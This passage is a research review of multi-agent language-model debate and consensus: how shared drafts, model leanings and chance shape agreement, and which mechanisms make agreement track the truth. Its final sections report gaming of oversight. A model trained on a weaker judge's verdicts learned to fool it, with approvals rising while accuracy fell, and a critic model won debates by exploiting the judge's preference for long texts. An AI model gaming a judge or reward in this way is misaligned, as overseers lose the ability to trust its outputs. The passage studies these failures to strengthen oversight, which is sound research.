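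Copies of a model clearly meet the assumption of a shared prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that the theorem carries over to language models if they roughly follow Bayes' rule when they learn from a prompt. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used chains of this kind to measure GPT-4's priors. In one, GPT-4 predicted how long a man of a given age would live. The program then picked a random age below that prediction and used it in the next prompt. Across nine tasks, the chains settled within about 1 to 11 steps.

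However, some models break the assumptions. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) told models how many of ten coin flips had landed heads and asked them to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They then used the predicted share to simulate ten new flips for the next step. GPT-4o mini behaved almost as if it repeated the proportion it was given, predicting 70 heads out of 100 after 7 out of 10.

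Under that rule, the expected number of heads stays the same, so the number of heads is a martingale, like the beliefs in the debate model. It changes at random until all ten flips are heads or all are tails, and then stays there. A chain that starts with seven heads ends with all heads 70% of the time, so the outcome depends on the start and on luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, however, reached the same range of results from every start, as did all the tested models on life expectancy.

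The theorem also requires learners to sample their hypotheses. Agents at a low temperature come closer to always choosing the most likely hypothesis, and the result then also depends on how much information they pass on. Agents in a debate usually read several responses instead of one, which further weakens the link between the prior and the outcome. The theorem doesn't apply if a chain can get stuck in more than one state. Large GPT-4o groups in the naming game come close to this case because they could remain on either of two words.

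### Shared leanings are often right

Training data contain much that is true, so models share knowledge as well as mistakes. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's expectations about quantities such as lifespans and cake baking times resembled people's. Models that share such knowledge can agree on a sensible answer even if their discussion adds nothing.

Kohli's results show that agreement still has some value. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they were split. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

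Some apparent errors also turn out to be mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 exam questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong according to the answer key. The models sometimes agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed. But faulty keys explain only part of the overlap. In the estimation tests, the researchers flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

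A shared leaning can lead copies of a model to agree on the truth, as in Yang's Qwen groups. But if their training data repeat a popular myth, they may agree just as readily on a false answer, as some of Dhayalkar's groups did.

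## Does a shared draft make the first version decisive?

If agents that take turns editing a shared draft change little, the first version largely determines the final one. This makes the result arbitrary only if first versions differ from run to run. Copies of a model tend to favor the same answer, so the final draft may reflect that shared tendency rather than chance.

A formula keeps the two conditions apart. Give each text a position from 0 (against) to 1 (for), and let s be the share of any difference between first versions that remains in the final texts. Over many runs,

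variance of final positions = s² × variance of first positions + variance from later chance

With s = 0.8, first versions with a standard deviation of 0.3 would alone give the final texts a standard deviation of 0.24. If the first versions had a standard deviation of only 0.05, they would contribute 0.04, even though the first version would be just as decisive.

### From the editing model to a drafting session

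The settings of the editing model translate into drafting habits:

| Setting in the model | Meaning in a drafting session |
|---|---|
| Tolerance (ε_A) | How much disagreement an editor leaves standing |
| Strength (μ_A) | How much of the gap one edit closes, and how far reading an acceptable draft moves the editor |
| Replacement | How often a fresh agent joins |

When agents tolerate a large gap between their own opinions and the draft, the first version becomes final. Suppose the agents' opinions lie between 0.3 and 0.9, and each agent tolerates a gap of up to 0.45. If the first draft is at 0.7, nobody edits it, every agent moves toward it, and the group agrees on 0.7. The same agents would have agreed on 0.5 if the first draft had been there.

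Weak edits have a similar effect in a short session. If each edit closes a fraction μ_A of the gap, the first version still contributes (1 − μ_A)^n of the draft's position after n edits. That share is 35% after ten edits that each close a tenth of the gap, but only 5% after five edits that each close 45% of it. Many of the sessions Becker and colleagues recorded ended within three turns, which left little time to overturn a first version.

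In the simulations by Iñiguez and colleagues, the product's first position is random and unrelated to any agent's opinion. In a drafting session, an agent usually writes the first version, so copies with the same leaning may start with a text that all of them can accept.

### What a single scale leaves out

Two texts can differ in many ways at once, so *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) treats each document as a point in a space that may have many dimensions. Every agent has an ideal document, and several agents can switch together to a newly proposed compromise. For example, a supporter and an opponent of a tram line can agree on a text that says to build it if the state pays half the cost, a condition neither had in mind at the start, whereas on a single scale they could only settle on a position between their own.

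Agents can also reach agreement by leaving out facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this in discussions of moral dilemmas and news topics. They split the background to each issue into short factual statements and marked those that could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a yes-or-no position. After three rounds on the news topics, GPT-4.1 agents' messages contained only 27% to 32% of the marked facts, depending on which agents could see one another's messages. Gemini 3 agents kept 62% to 65%, and Qwen 3.5 agents kept 70% to 72%.

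These agents wrote separate messages, and a fact counted as lost if nobody repeated it in the latest round. Such a loss could do more harm in joint drafting, because an agent that sees only the current draft can't restore a fact that an earlier editor deleted unless it already knows that fact.

The editing model also uses one number for both how heavily a language model edits a draft and how far reading a draft shifts its view. A language model might rewrite most of a draft it rejects but hardly change its own view after reading one it accepts, which would favor the last editor. A language model that changes only a few words and readily adopts the draft's view would favor the first.

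Models differ in how heavily they edit. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted so much text over ten revisions that the meaning drifted, while GPT-4o made conservative changes. The heavier editor would leave less of a first version in place, but how much a model writes doesn't show how far its opinion moves when it reads a draft.

### Agents that begin each turn afresh

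In the editing model, an agent that has moved toward the product stays there until something else moves it. But a language model without memory, whose prompt contains only the task and the current draft, starts every turn with its original leaning, apart from some randomness. A group of such models resembles one in which newcomers replace everyone after each turn, except that these newcomers differ little from one another.

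Such a group can agree permanently with much less tolerance. The editing model's threshold of 1/(2 − μ_A) applies when newcomers can hold any opinion from 0 to 1. If all opinions and the first draft lie within a range of width w, the threshold falls to w/(2 − μ_A). With w = 0.1 and μ_A = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.053 instead of 0.53.

Memoryless agents also limit what an opposed first draft can achieve. Suppose that every agent leans toward 0.7, tolerates a gap of 0.1 and closes 30% of the gap with each edit:

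| First draft | Positions after successive edits | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35, 0.46, 0.53, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.84, 0.80 | 0.80 |

The agents stop editing as soon as the draft comes within their tolerance, so each text ends slightly on the side where it began. The drafts start 0.70 apart and finish 0.18 apart. With these agents, the final texts can differ by at most 0.2, twice the tolerance, however extreme the first drafts were.

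There is some evidence of such a return to the model's leaning. Wan and colleagues assigned each agent a position but report that the final positions remained tied to the underlying model's leaning. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, teams with a hierarchy produced more cautious reports on 43 products than teams without one. The first drafts by writers in the hierarchical teams were no more cautious than the other teams' reports, so the whole difference arose during revision.

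Three of those reports reached a third draft. Hedging expressions per 1,000 words rose from 1.2 to 3.6 in one report, from 3.1 to 4.9 in another and from 2.4 to 9.4 in the last. Revision may have moved the texts toward the model's usual level of hedging, but an instruction to revise could also have prompted the writer to add caveats. The first version did not determine the tone of the final report in any of the three cases.

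### What survives repeated rewriting

People also return to shared expectations when they pass information along a chain. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites a 2007 experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The chains reached a rising straight line within one to four learners, whatever the first person saw. How fast this happens depends on how much information each learner receives. An editor receives the entire draft, so a first version might last longer.

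*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested such chains with language models. Each agent saw only an instruction and the text from the agent before it. For every combination of six models and three instructions, the researchers ran five chains of 50 rewrites from each of 20 human-written texts. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts had become.

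To measure how much of the first text's influence remained, they calculated the slope of final against original values (the s used above), as Yang did for discussions. The slope was between −1 and 1 for every model, instruction and property, which implies that the first text's influence would fade entirely in a long enough chain.

How quickly the original text's influence faded depended on the instruction. The influence was strongest when agents had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they continued it. The rate also depended on which property of the text was measured. Toxicity soon fell to almost zero, while chains that only rephrased the text largely preserved how positive it was.

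A slope of zero shows that the original no longer matters, but not what determines the final value instead. It would be zero if every chain ended at the same value, and also if chance sent each chain to one of two values. For both Llama 3 models, the final texts formed two peaks in how positive they were. Chance could have decided which peak each chain reached, or some originals might always lead to one peak and the rest to the other. The researchers published all their chains, so anyone could check whether the five that began with the same text ended at different peaks.

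In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that much more of the first version survived when the instructions were strict. GPT-5.5 revised 50 machine learning abstracts ten times each. The prompt told it to improve the writing but to preserve every claim, method and number, and to leave good sentences alone.

At temperature 0, the first revision changed about 6% of the text on average, and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a point at which another revision changed nothing, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature, the size of the edits followed the curve

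Δ_t ≈ 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

where Δ_t is the share of the text that changes at step t, counted from 0. The part of the edit above the floor of 0.7% shrinks by about 60% each time. Over ten revisions, these edits add up to about 17% of the text, so more than four fifths of a typical abstract survived.

Wu and colleagues describe this as movement toward a form of text the model prefers. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model makes a few improvements and then has little left to fix. To tell these explanations apart, they would have needed to start from several different versions of the same abstract. The model's preference would have decided the result if all the versions ended as nearly the same text, and the first version would have decided it if each stayed close to where it began.

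Drafts don't always stabilize, though. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merged them back in date order. Each edit took place in a new session. After 20 edits, the documents from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost 25% of their content on average, and the damage kept growing in longer tests.

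Most of the damage came from a few large failures. About 80% of the total loss occurred in pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points out of 100, and 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one such failure. Chance can therefore affect a draft at any edit, including a late one. However, some documents may be harder to edit than others, and damage to a document does not necessarily change its conclusion.

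### One agent that merges all the replies

A group can also share a text without taking turns. Choi and colleagues tested "centralized" debates, in which one agent merges all the replies into a new answer every round. They compared these with single agents and with majority votes:

| | One agent | Merged, two rounds | Merged, five rounds | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 76.9% |
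| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4% | 43.0% | 55.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 87.1% | 73.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 60.9% | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 73.2% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 89.0% |

Merging did worse than voting, more likely because the merging agent combined the answers poorly than because the group locked in an early error. If the group had locked in the answer of an agent chosen at random, it would have been right about as often as a single agent, but Qwen's merged answers in arithmetic were right only about half as often. Perhaps merging went poorly because the agent has to read several solutions and write its own in at most 512 tokens. On the five benchmarks without mathematics, Qwen's merged answers averaged 68.5% after two rounds, close to the vote's 69.1%.

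The Llama results are harder to interpret. After two rounds, the merged answers were about as accurate as a single agent's. This could happen if the merger locked in a random answer, or if it ignored the replies and solved the problem itself. Choi and colleagues report only accuracy, which can't separate these explanations, but repeated runs could. If a random early answer had locked in, the merged answer would stay the same from round to round but differ between runs of the same question.

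Their flat scores for news summaries are weak evidence about shared drafts, because each agent kept its own summary and each round's score was the best agent's.

### Voting on paragraphs

Instead of a merging agent, a fixed rule can assemble the document from votes on paragraphs. *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) calls such a rule stable if any series of votes can be followed by further votes after which the document would never change again.

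They proved that a rule based only on everyone's current votes can't be stable unless it rules out some documents in advance. The proof starts by assuming that a document has become fixed. All the agents then switch their votes to a different document. Because the rule uses only these new votes, it must produce the new document, which means that the old one was never fixed.

A stable rule must therefore take account of history. Finanser and Talmon propose rules that make it harder for a paragraph to qualify as the process goes on. This gives early paragraphs an advantage even if the voting agents don't tend to favor what they read first. The same proof shows that, under a stable rule, the final document may no longer be the one that satisfies the group most.

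### When people and agents describe the same shape

Agents can shape a common wording just by being numerous and similar to one another. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 participants described an abstract shape made of puzzle pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired participants at random. Each partner wrote a description, then saw the other's description and a similarity score. The agents ran a Qwen model that can process images.

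| Share of agents | Similarity of the final descriptions, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

Groups with few agents agreed on a human way of describing the shape, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many agents agreed on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Chen and colleagues also scored who had introduced the words that lasted, adjusting for group size so that 50% would mean agents and people had equal influence per head. Agents scored 60.7% where they made up a third of the participants.

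The agents' descriptions were more alike than people's before anyone had interacted, and they changed less in later rounds. People adopted more of their partners' wording in the first 20 rounds. In groups that were 75% agents, people converged on the agents' way of describing the shape but were less satisfied with the result than people in groups with few agents.

This looks like bias-driven consensus, because the agents started with a shared way of describing the shape and the group moved toward it. However, the condition with 12.5% agents had only three agents, enough for one group of 24. If the other conditions also had only one group each, luck could explain some of the rise and fall in agreement. Luck is less likely to explain the very large change in vocabulary. Each participant wrote their own text, so the experiment tests the influence of shared wording rather than a shared draft.

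### An experiment with opposed first drafts

Searches of preprints found no study that randomly assigns opposing first drafts to groups of language models and repeats each run. Perez and colleagues came closest. They varied the first text and ran five chains from each, but their agents had no disagreement to settle, and the researchers did not measure which side a text took or whether it was true.

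The missing experiment would start with questions, some debatable and some with known answers. For each question, the researchers would prepare several drafts on each side, matched for length and quality. They would need more than one per side because wording alone can change a committee's decision, as Shimao and colleagues found. A program would then randomly assign one draft to each group and tell the agents that an earlier editor wrote it.

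Three controls would help to explain the results:

- Groups without a prepared draft, whose first agent writes its own, would show how much first versions normally vary.
- Agents that answer separately and then vote would show what the model favors without a shared text.
- A single agent that revises the draft as many times as a group does would show how much of the change needs a group at all.

If final positions vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, each of these conditions needs about 140 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two conditions at the usual 5% significance level. The people scoring final positions should not know how each text began. Two of them should score some of the same texts, so that the researchers can subtract disagreement between scorers from the variation they attribute to chance.

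For the tram line, invented results from 100 runs on each side might look like this:

| What decides the result | Runs that end in favor, from a draft in favor | Runs that end in favor, from a draft against |
|---|---|---|
| The first version | 92 | 9 |
| The model's leaning | 88 | 84 |
| Chance during editing | 52 | 47 |

Real results would probably be a mixture, and a second model would help to divide the variation into its parts. Suppose that the drafts start at 0.9 and 0.1, and that the final texts have these average positions:

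| | Draft in favor | Draft against |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The overall average is 0.55. Texts that began in favor average 0.65 and those that began against average 0.45. Each is 0.10 from the overall average, so the first draft contributes a variance of 0.10² = 0.01. The two models average 0.70 and 0.40, so the model contributes 0.15² = 0.0225. If runs of the same model from the same draft have a standard deviation of 0.05, chance adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The first draft then accounts for 29% of the variation, the model for 64% and chance for 7%. If a draft moved one model more than the other, this interaction would also contribute to the variation.

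In this example, a gap of 0.8 between the first drafts leaves a gap of 0.2 between the final texts, so s = 0.25. The researchers could compare s for agents that remember their earlier turns and agents that don't. If agents without memory return to their leaning, s should be smaller for them, and more extreme first drafts should not push the final texts much further apart.

The researchers should also plot the final positions, because texts scattered around the middle of the scale can have the same standard deviation as texts that form two separate peaks. Only two peaks would resemble the symmetry breaking in the editing model.

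Dividing up the variation between runs can't reveal a bias that all the models share. If every run ended at 0.9, there would be no variation to explain, even though the models' common training might have fully determined the result. Questions with known answers could expose such a bias. For example, 97 is prime, but 91 is not, because it equals 7 × 13. If groups called both numbers prime whichever draft they received, a shared bias would have determined their answers.

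## What can make agreement follow the truth?

A group that calls both 97 and 91 prime needs something that leads it to different answers for the two numbers. The editing model can't provide this, because no position on its scale is correct. *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2006) describes a related model of opinions in which one position is correct and some agents' opinions are pulled toward it.

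### A pull toward the true value

As in the conversations of the editing model, agents listen only to others whose opinions are within a tolerance ε of their own. In every round, all agents update at once:

new opinion = α × true value + (1 − α) × average opinion within ε

The average includes the agent's own opinion. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. Riegler and Douven interpret it as the influence of experiments whose results point toward the true value. Truth seekers are agents with an α above 0, and the others only average opinions.

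Suppose the true value is 0.8, the tolerance is 0.2 and ten agents all start at 0.5. Two of them are truth seekers with α = 0.5. In the first round, they move halfway to the truth while the other eight stay where they are. From then on, the eight hear two opinions higher than their own and start to follow:

| Round | Two truth seekers | Other eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
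| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

As long as all agents stay within each other's tolerance, the distance between the group's average and the truth shrinks by a fraction mα/n each round, where m is the number of truth seekers and n is the size of the group. In this example, the fraction is 10%. Eight agents with no evidence of their own end up at the truth, and they would have ended up somewhere else if the truth had been different.

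A stronger pull toward the truth can prevent this. With α = 0.9, the two truth seekers jump to 0.77 in the first round. They are then 0.27 away from the others, too far to influence them, so the others stay at 0.5 forever.

Adding truth seekers can also keep other agents from reaching the truth. Suppose three agents start at 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5, the truth is 0.8, and truth seekers have an α of 0.9. If only the first agent is a truth seeker, the middle agent stays close to both others long enough to bring the third along, and all three reach the truth. If the middle agent is also a truth seeker, it jumps to 0.785 while the third moves only to 0.575. That 0.21 gap is slightly too wide for the middle agent to influence the third, which stays behind.

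Hegselmann and Krause proved that if every agent is drawn even slightly toward the truth, the group will agree on it under fairly weak conditions. They also proved that a single such agent, called a truth seeker, can sometimes lead everyone to the truth. Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, later showed that truth seekers always reach the truth eventually, even if other agents draw them away from it for a long time. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the other agents will reach the truth, and those who start too far away may never be influenced by a truth seeker.

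In *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking*, Su and Yu (2017) simulated 20 agents with random starting opinions, a tolerance of 0.2 and a true value of 0.8. Ten were truth seekers with α = 0.5, but some of the other ten never reached the truth. When Su and Yu also shifted every opinion at random by up to 0.02 per round, all 20 approached the truth. They proved that with small enough random shifts, one truth seeker is enough to bring the whole group close to the truth from any starting point. The proof relies on chance runs of favorable shifts that eventually close any gap, like the streaks of edits in the editing model, so it sets no useful limit on how long this takes.

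The mathematics would be the same if the agents were pulled toward a false value. The anchors that Pokharel and Dantu fitted to language models have a similar form, but they represent the model's existing beliefs. If all the agents are copies of a model that has learned a myth as fact, a slight shared pull toward the myth is enough to make them agree on it. Agreement can follow the truth only if the pull comes from something that would change if the facts did.

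### Protecting right answers in a debate

In the martingale model of Choi and colleagues, ordinary debate does not, on average, move agents toward the truth. They therefore tried three changes to the rules. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under the second, an agent copies the previous majority with a probability of 30% and otherwise answers afresh. Under the third, an agent that has given the correct answer once keeps it for the rest of the debate. The third rule needs the answer key, so it can only indicate how much improvement is possible.

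These are the averages over seven benchmarks for five Qwen2.5-7B agents, with five rounds in each debate:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.8% |
| Keep answers that match the majority | 75.2% |
| Copy the majority 30% of the time | 75.8% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% |
| Keep answers known to be correct | 82.9% |

(The same paper's main comparison gives 70.5% for the ordinary debate, because its score for formal logic is lower.)

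Both usable rules improve on ordinary debate, but neither does as well as the plain vote. The same was true in shorter debates and when each agent saw fewer of the others. About two thirds of the improvement comes from arithmetic, where ordinary debate did unusually badly.

The two rules pull agents toward the majority's answer, which serves as a proxy for the truth. They therefore protect that answer whether it is right or wrong.

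The 82.9% overstates what agents could gain from one another, because part of it comes from repeated tries. An agent guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in six tries 82% of the time, and the third rule would then keep that answer.

### Giving confident answers more weight

Agents could also give more weight to answers that are more likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues had agents state their confidence with each answer, and extended the count model so that an answer adds its confidence to the counts instead of 1.

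Suppose an agent has 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.60. It then reads three right answers and two wrong ones:

| Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

If right and wrong answers come with equal confidence, the expected belief in the right answer does not change, as in ordinary debate. If right answers tend to come with more confidence, that expected belief rises from round to round. Zhu and colleagues prove this for identical agents that all see one another. If wrong answers come with more confidence, weighting answers by confidence makes the group worse.

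Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state confidence that matches their accuracy. For a stated confidence w between 0 and 1, the training reward is proportional to log(w) if the answer is right and log(1 − w) if it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of −0.61 if it states 0.7 and −0.76 if it states 0.9, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward. A second part of the reward, for correct answers, trained agents to use the confidence that others stated.

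They also made the first answers more varied. They sampled ten answers and started the debate with five that included as many different answers as possible, instead of five random ones. This raised the share of questions with at least one right first answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The table shows the results for Qwen. The last two tests were not part of the training:

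| Test | Vote | Ordinary debate | Varied answers | Confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.8% | 84.7% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.2% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 33.5% | 33.9% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| School science (ARC) | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 91.1% | 89.0% |

The combination beat the vote in all 16 comparisons (two models, each on eight sets of questions), though by as little as 0.2 points. Varied answers alone did worse than the vote in five of them.

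Variety weakens a correct majority. If seven of ten sampled answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the most varied set of five contains only two right answers, while a random set would usually contain three or four. The agents then have to recognize the right answer, because they can no longer rely on it being the most common. The proof that variety helps assumes that debates with more distinct first answers are at least as likely to succeed.

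Some of the improvement might have come from the extra training itself. To test this, Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to pick the best answer without rewarding accurate confidence. When both groups started with varied first answers, the agents trained on confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons. The main results don't include a vote among the trained agents, which would show how much the debate added.

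Agreement follows the truth here because the agents were trained with an answer key, which taught them when to be confident. What they learned carried over to two new tests of a similar kind. It may not carry over to forecasts or policy recommendations, where the agents' confidence may have little to do with whether they are right.

### Debating only when a model is unsure

If debate corrects some answers and spoils others, it makes sense to save it for questions the model would probably get wrong alone. In the method of Yoa and colleagues, one model, the leader, first answers alone. A program then checks the token probabilities in its answer. If the leader gave any token a low probability, or spread its probability over many alternatives, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, another agent offers support, and an expert agent can step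 in after that. The process stops as soon as the leader's answer passes the check.

The trigger is therefore the leader's own uncertainty, with no vote involved. Yoa and colleagues compared the method with a vote of seven answers and a debate among three agents. Here are two of their comparisons, with the average number of tokens per question:

| | One answer | Vote | Debate | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
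| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| Tokens | 700 | 5,200 | 11,800 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% | 84.7% | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Tokens | 1,600 | 11,700 | 29,100 | 2,600 |

The selective method's lead over the vote on MATH-500 is only four questions out of 500, so its clear benefit is that it matched the vote with about a fifth of the tokens.

It works because these models' uncertainty helps predict whether their answers are right. On MATH-500, 85.5% of answers were right when their least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 0.5. But about one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong, and these are the least likely to be re-examined, because a model that is highly confident in a myth would never start a debate about it.

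A split vote is another possible trigger, but it doesn't show which side is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents split two to one in 39.1% of 1,754 debates, and the lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of those cases. Always siding with the dissenter would therefore do more harm than good. Asking another model to decide may not help either. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* cites an experiment in which a model read the whole debate and could overturn the majority, but only 42.7% of its reversals were improvements.

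### Running the code

Sometimes a group can test an answer directly. For example, agents can run a program that is supposed to sort a list and see whether it does, and the result doesn't depend on what they think.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* measures how much an outside check can help when it counts as one vote among seven. Seven models from different companies judged whether 600 short programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds of debate. The check ran each program on a fifth of its test cases. The researcher then replaced one judge's vote with the check's result, and repeated this for each of the seven judges.

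A single vote can change the outcome only if the judges are split four to three. Before the debate, the panel's majority was also less accurate on these splits, at 65.3% compared with 85.5% on the rest. But such splits became rare after one round of debate. Among the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

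Before the debate, the check changed the majority's decision in 8 of 2,037 replacements, each time for the better. After one or more rounds, it changed none. The eight corrections involved only two programs, so the benefit was already tiny. The 291 programs were also easier than the rest. The loss of disagreement matters more. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous, so nothing in the votes showed which verdicts needed checking.

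The paper recommends running the check before the agents see one another's verdicts. There is also a case for letting a failed check veto an answer, because a veto pulls agreement toward the truth far more strongly than a check the agents can outvote. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, even if seven judges approve of it. Passing is weaker evidence, because the tests may not cover the case where the program fails.

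### Checking a proof by computer

A mathematical proof allows a more complete check. If a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can verify every step. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a very large group of agents produced such a proof. The question was whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, so that a flow that starts smoothly speeds up without limit in a finite time.

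OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also encouraged different approaches, and later used its coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents solved the problem by proving that the flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

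The agents sent 2.7 million messages while they worked on this problem, and these exchanges may well have helped them find the proof. But Lean checked the proof independently of their agreement. It would have rejected an argument with a faulty step even if all 10,000 agents had been convinced by it, and accepted a valid proof that only one agent believed in. Early luck could still have influenced which approach the agents pursued.

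People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. A correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass Lean's check.

Few questions that groups of agents discuss can be checked this thoroughly. For the tram line, a program could add up the costs and confirm that a cited report exists, but it couldn't determine whether the town should build the line. Such checks can keep false claims out of a recommendation, but the agents may still reach their conclusion by chance or because they share a leaning.

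### Debate before a judge

In another kind of debate, a person or a weaker model decides who is right, so the debating models don't have to agree. Two models argue for opposite answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticizes it. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than the people do. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 13.4% of the systems it surveys have a judge evaluate the arguments, while 46.4% settle on an answer by majority vote.

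A true claim should be easier to defend than a false one when an opponent is looking for mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this by having two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

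The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question the model. A weighted vote among several people did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Despite the gain, a single judge was only 7.6 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, which would be right half the time.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Using a panel of judges can also bring back the conformity that judged debate avoids. When several copies of a model judged together and discussed their verdicts, a minority that was right gave in more often than a minority that was wrong.

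Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a condition that may explain such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one as judge. Adding a critic helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

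Debate can also help during training, when a model that learns from a judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. With a critic trained to persuade the judge, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%.

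The critic could fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.
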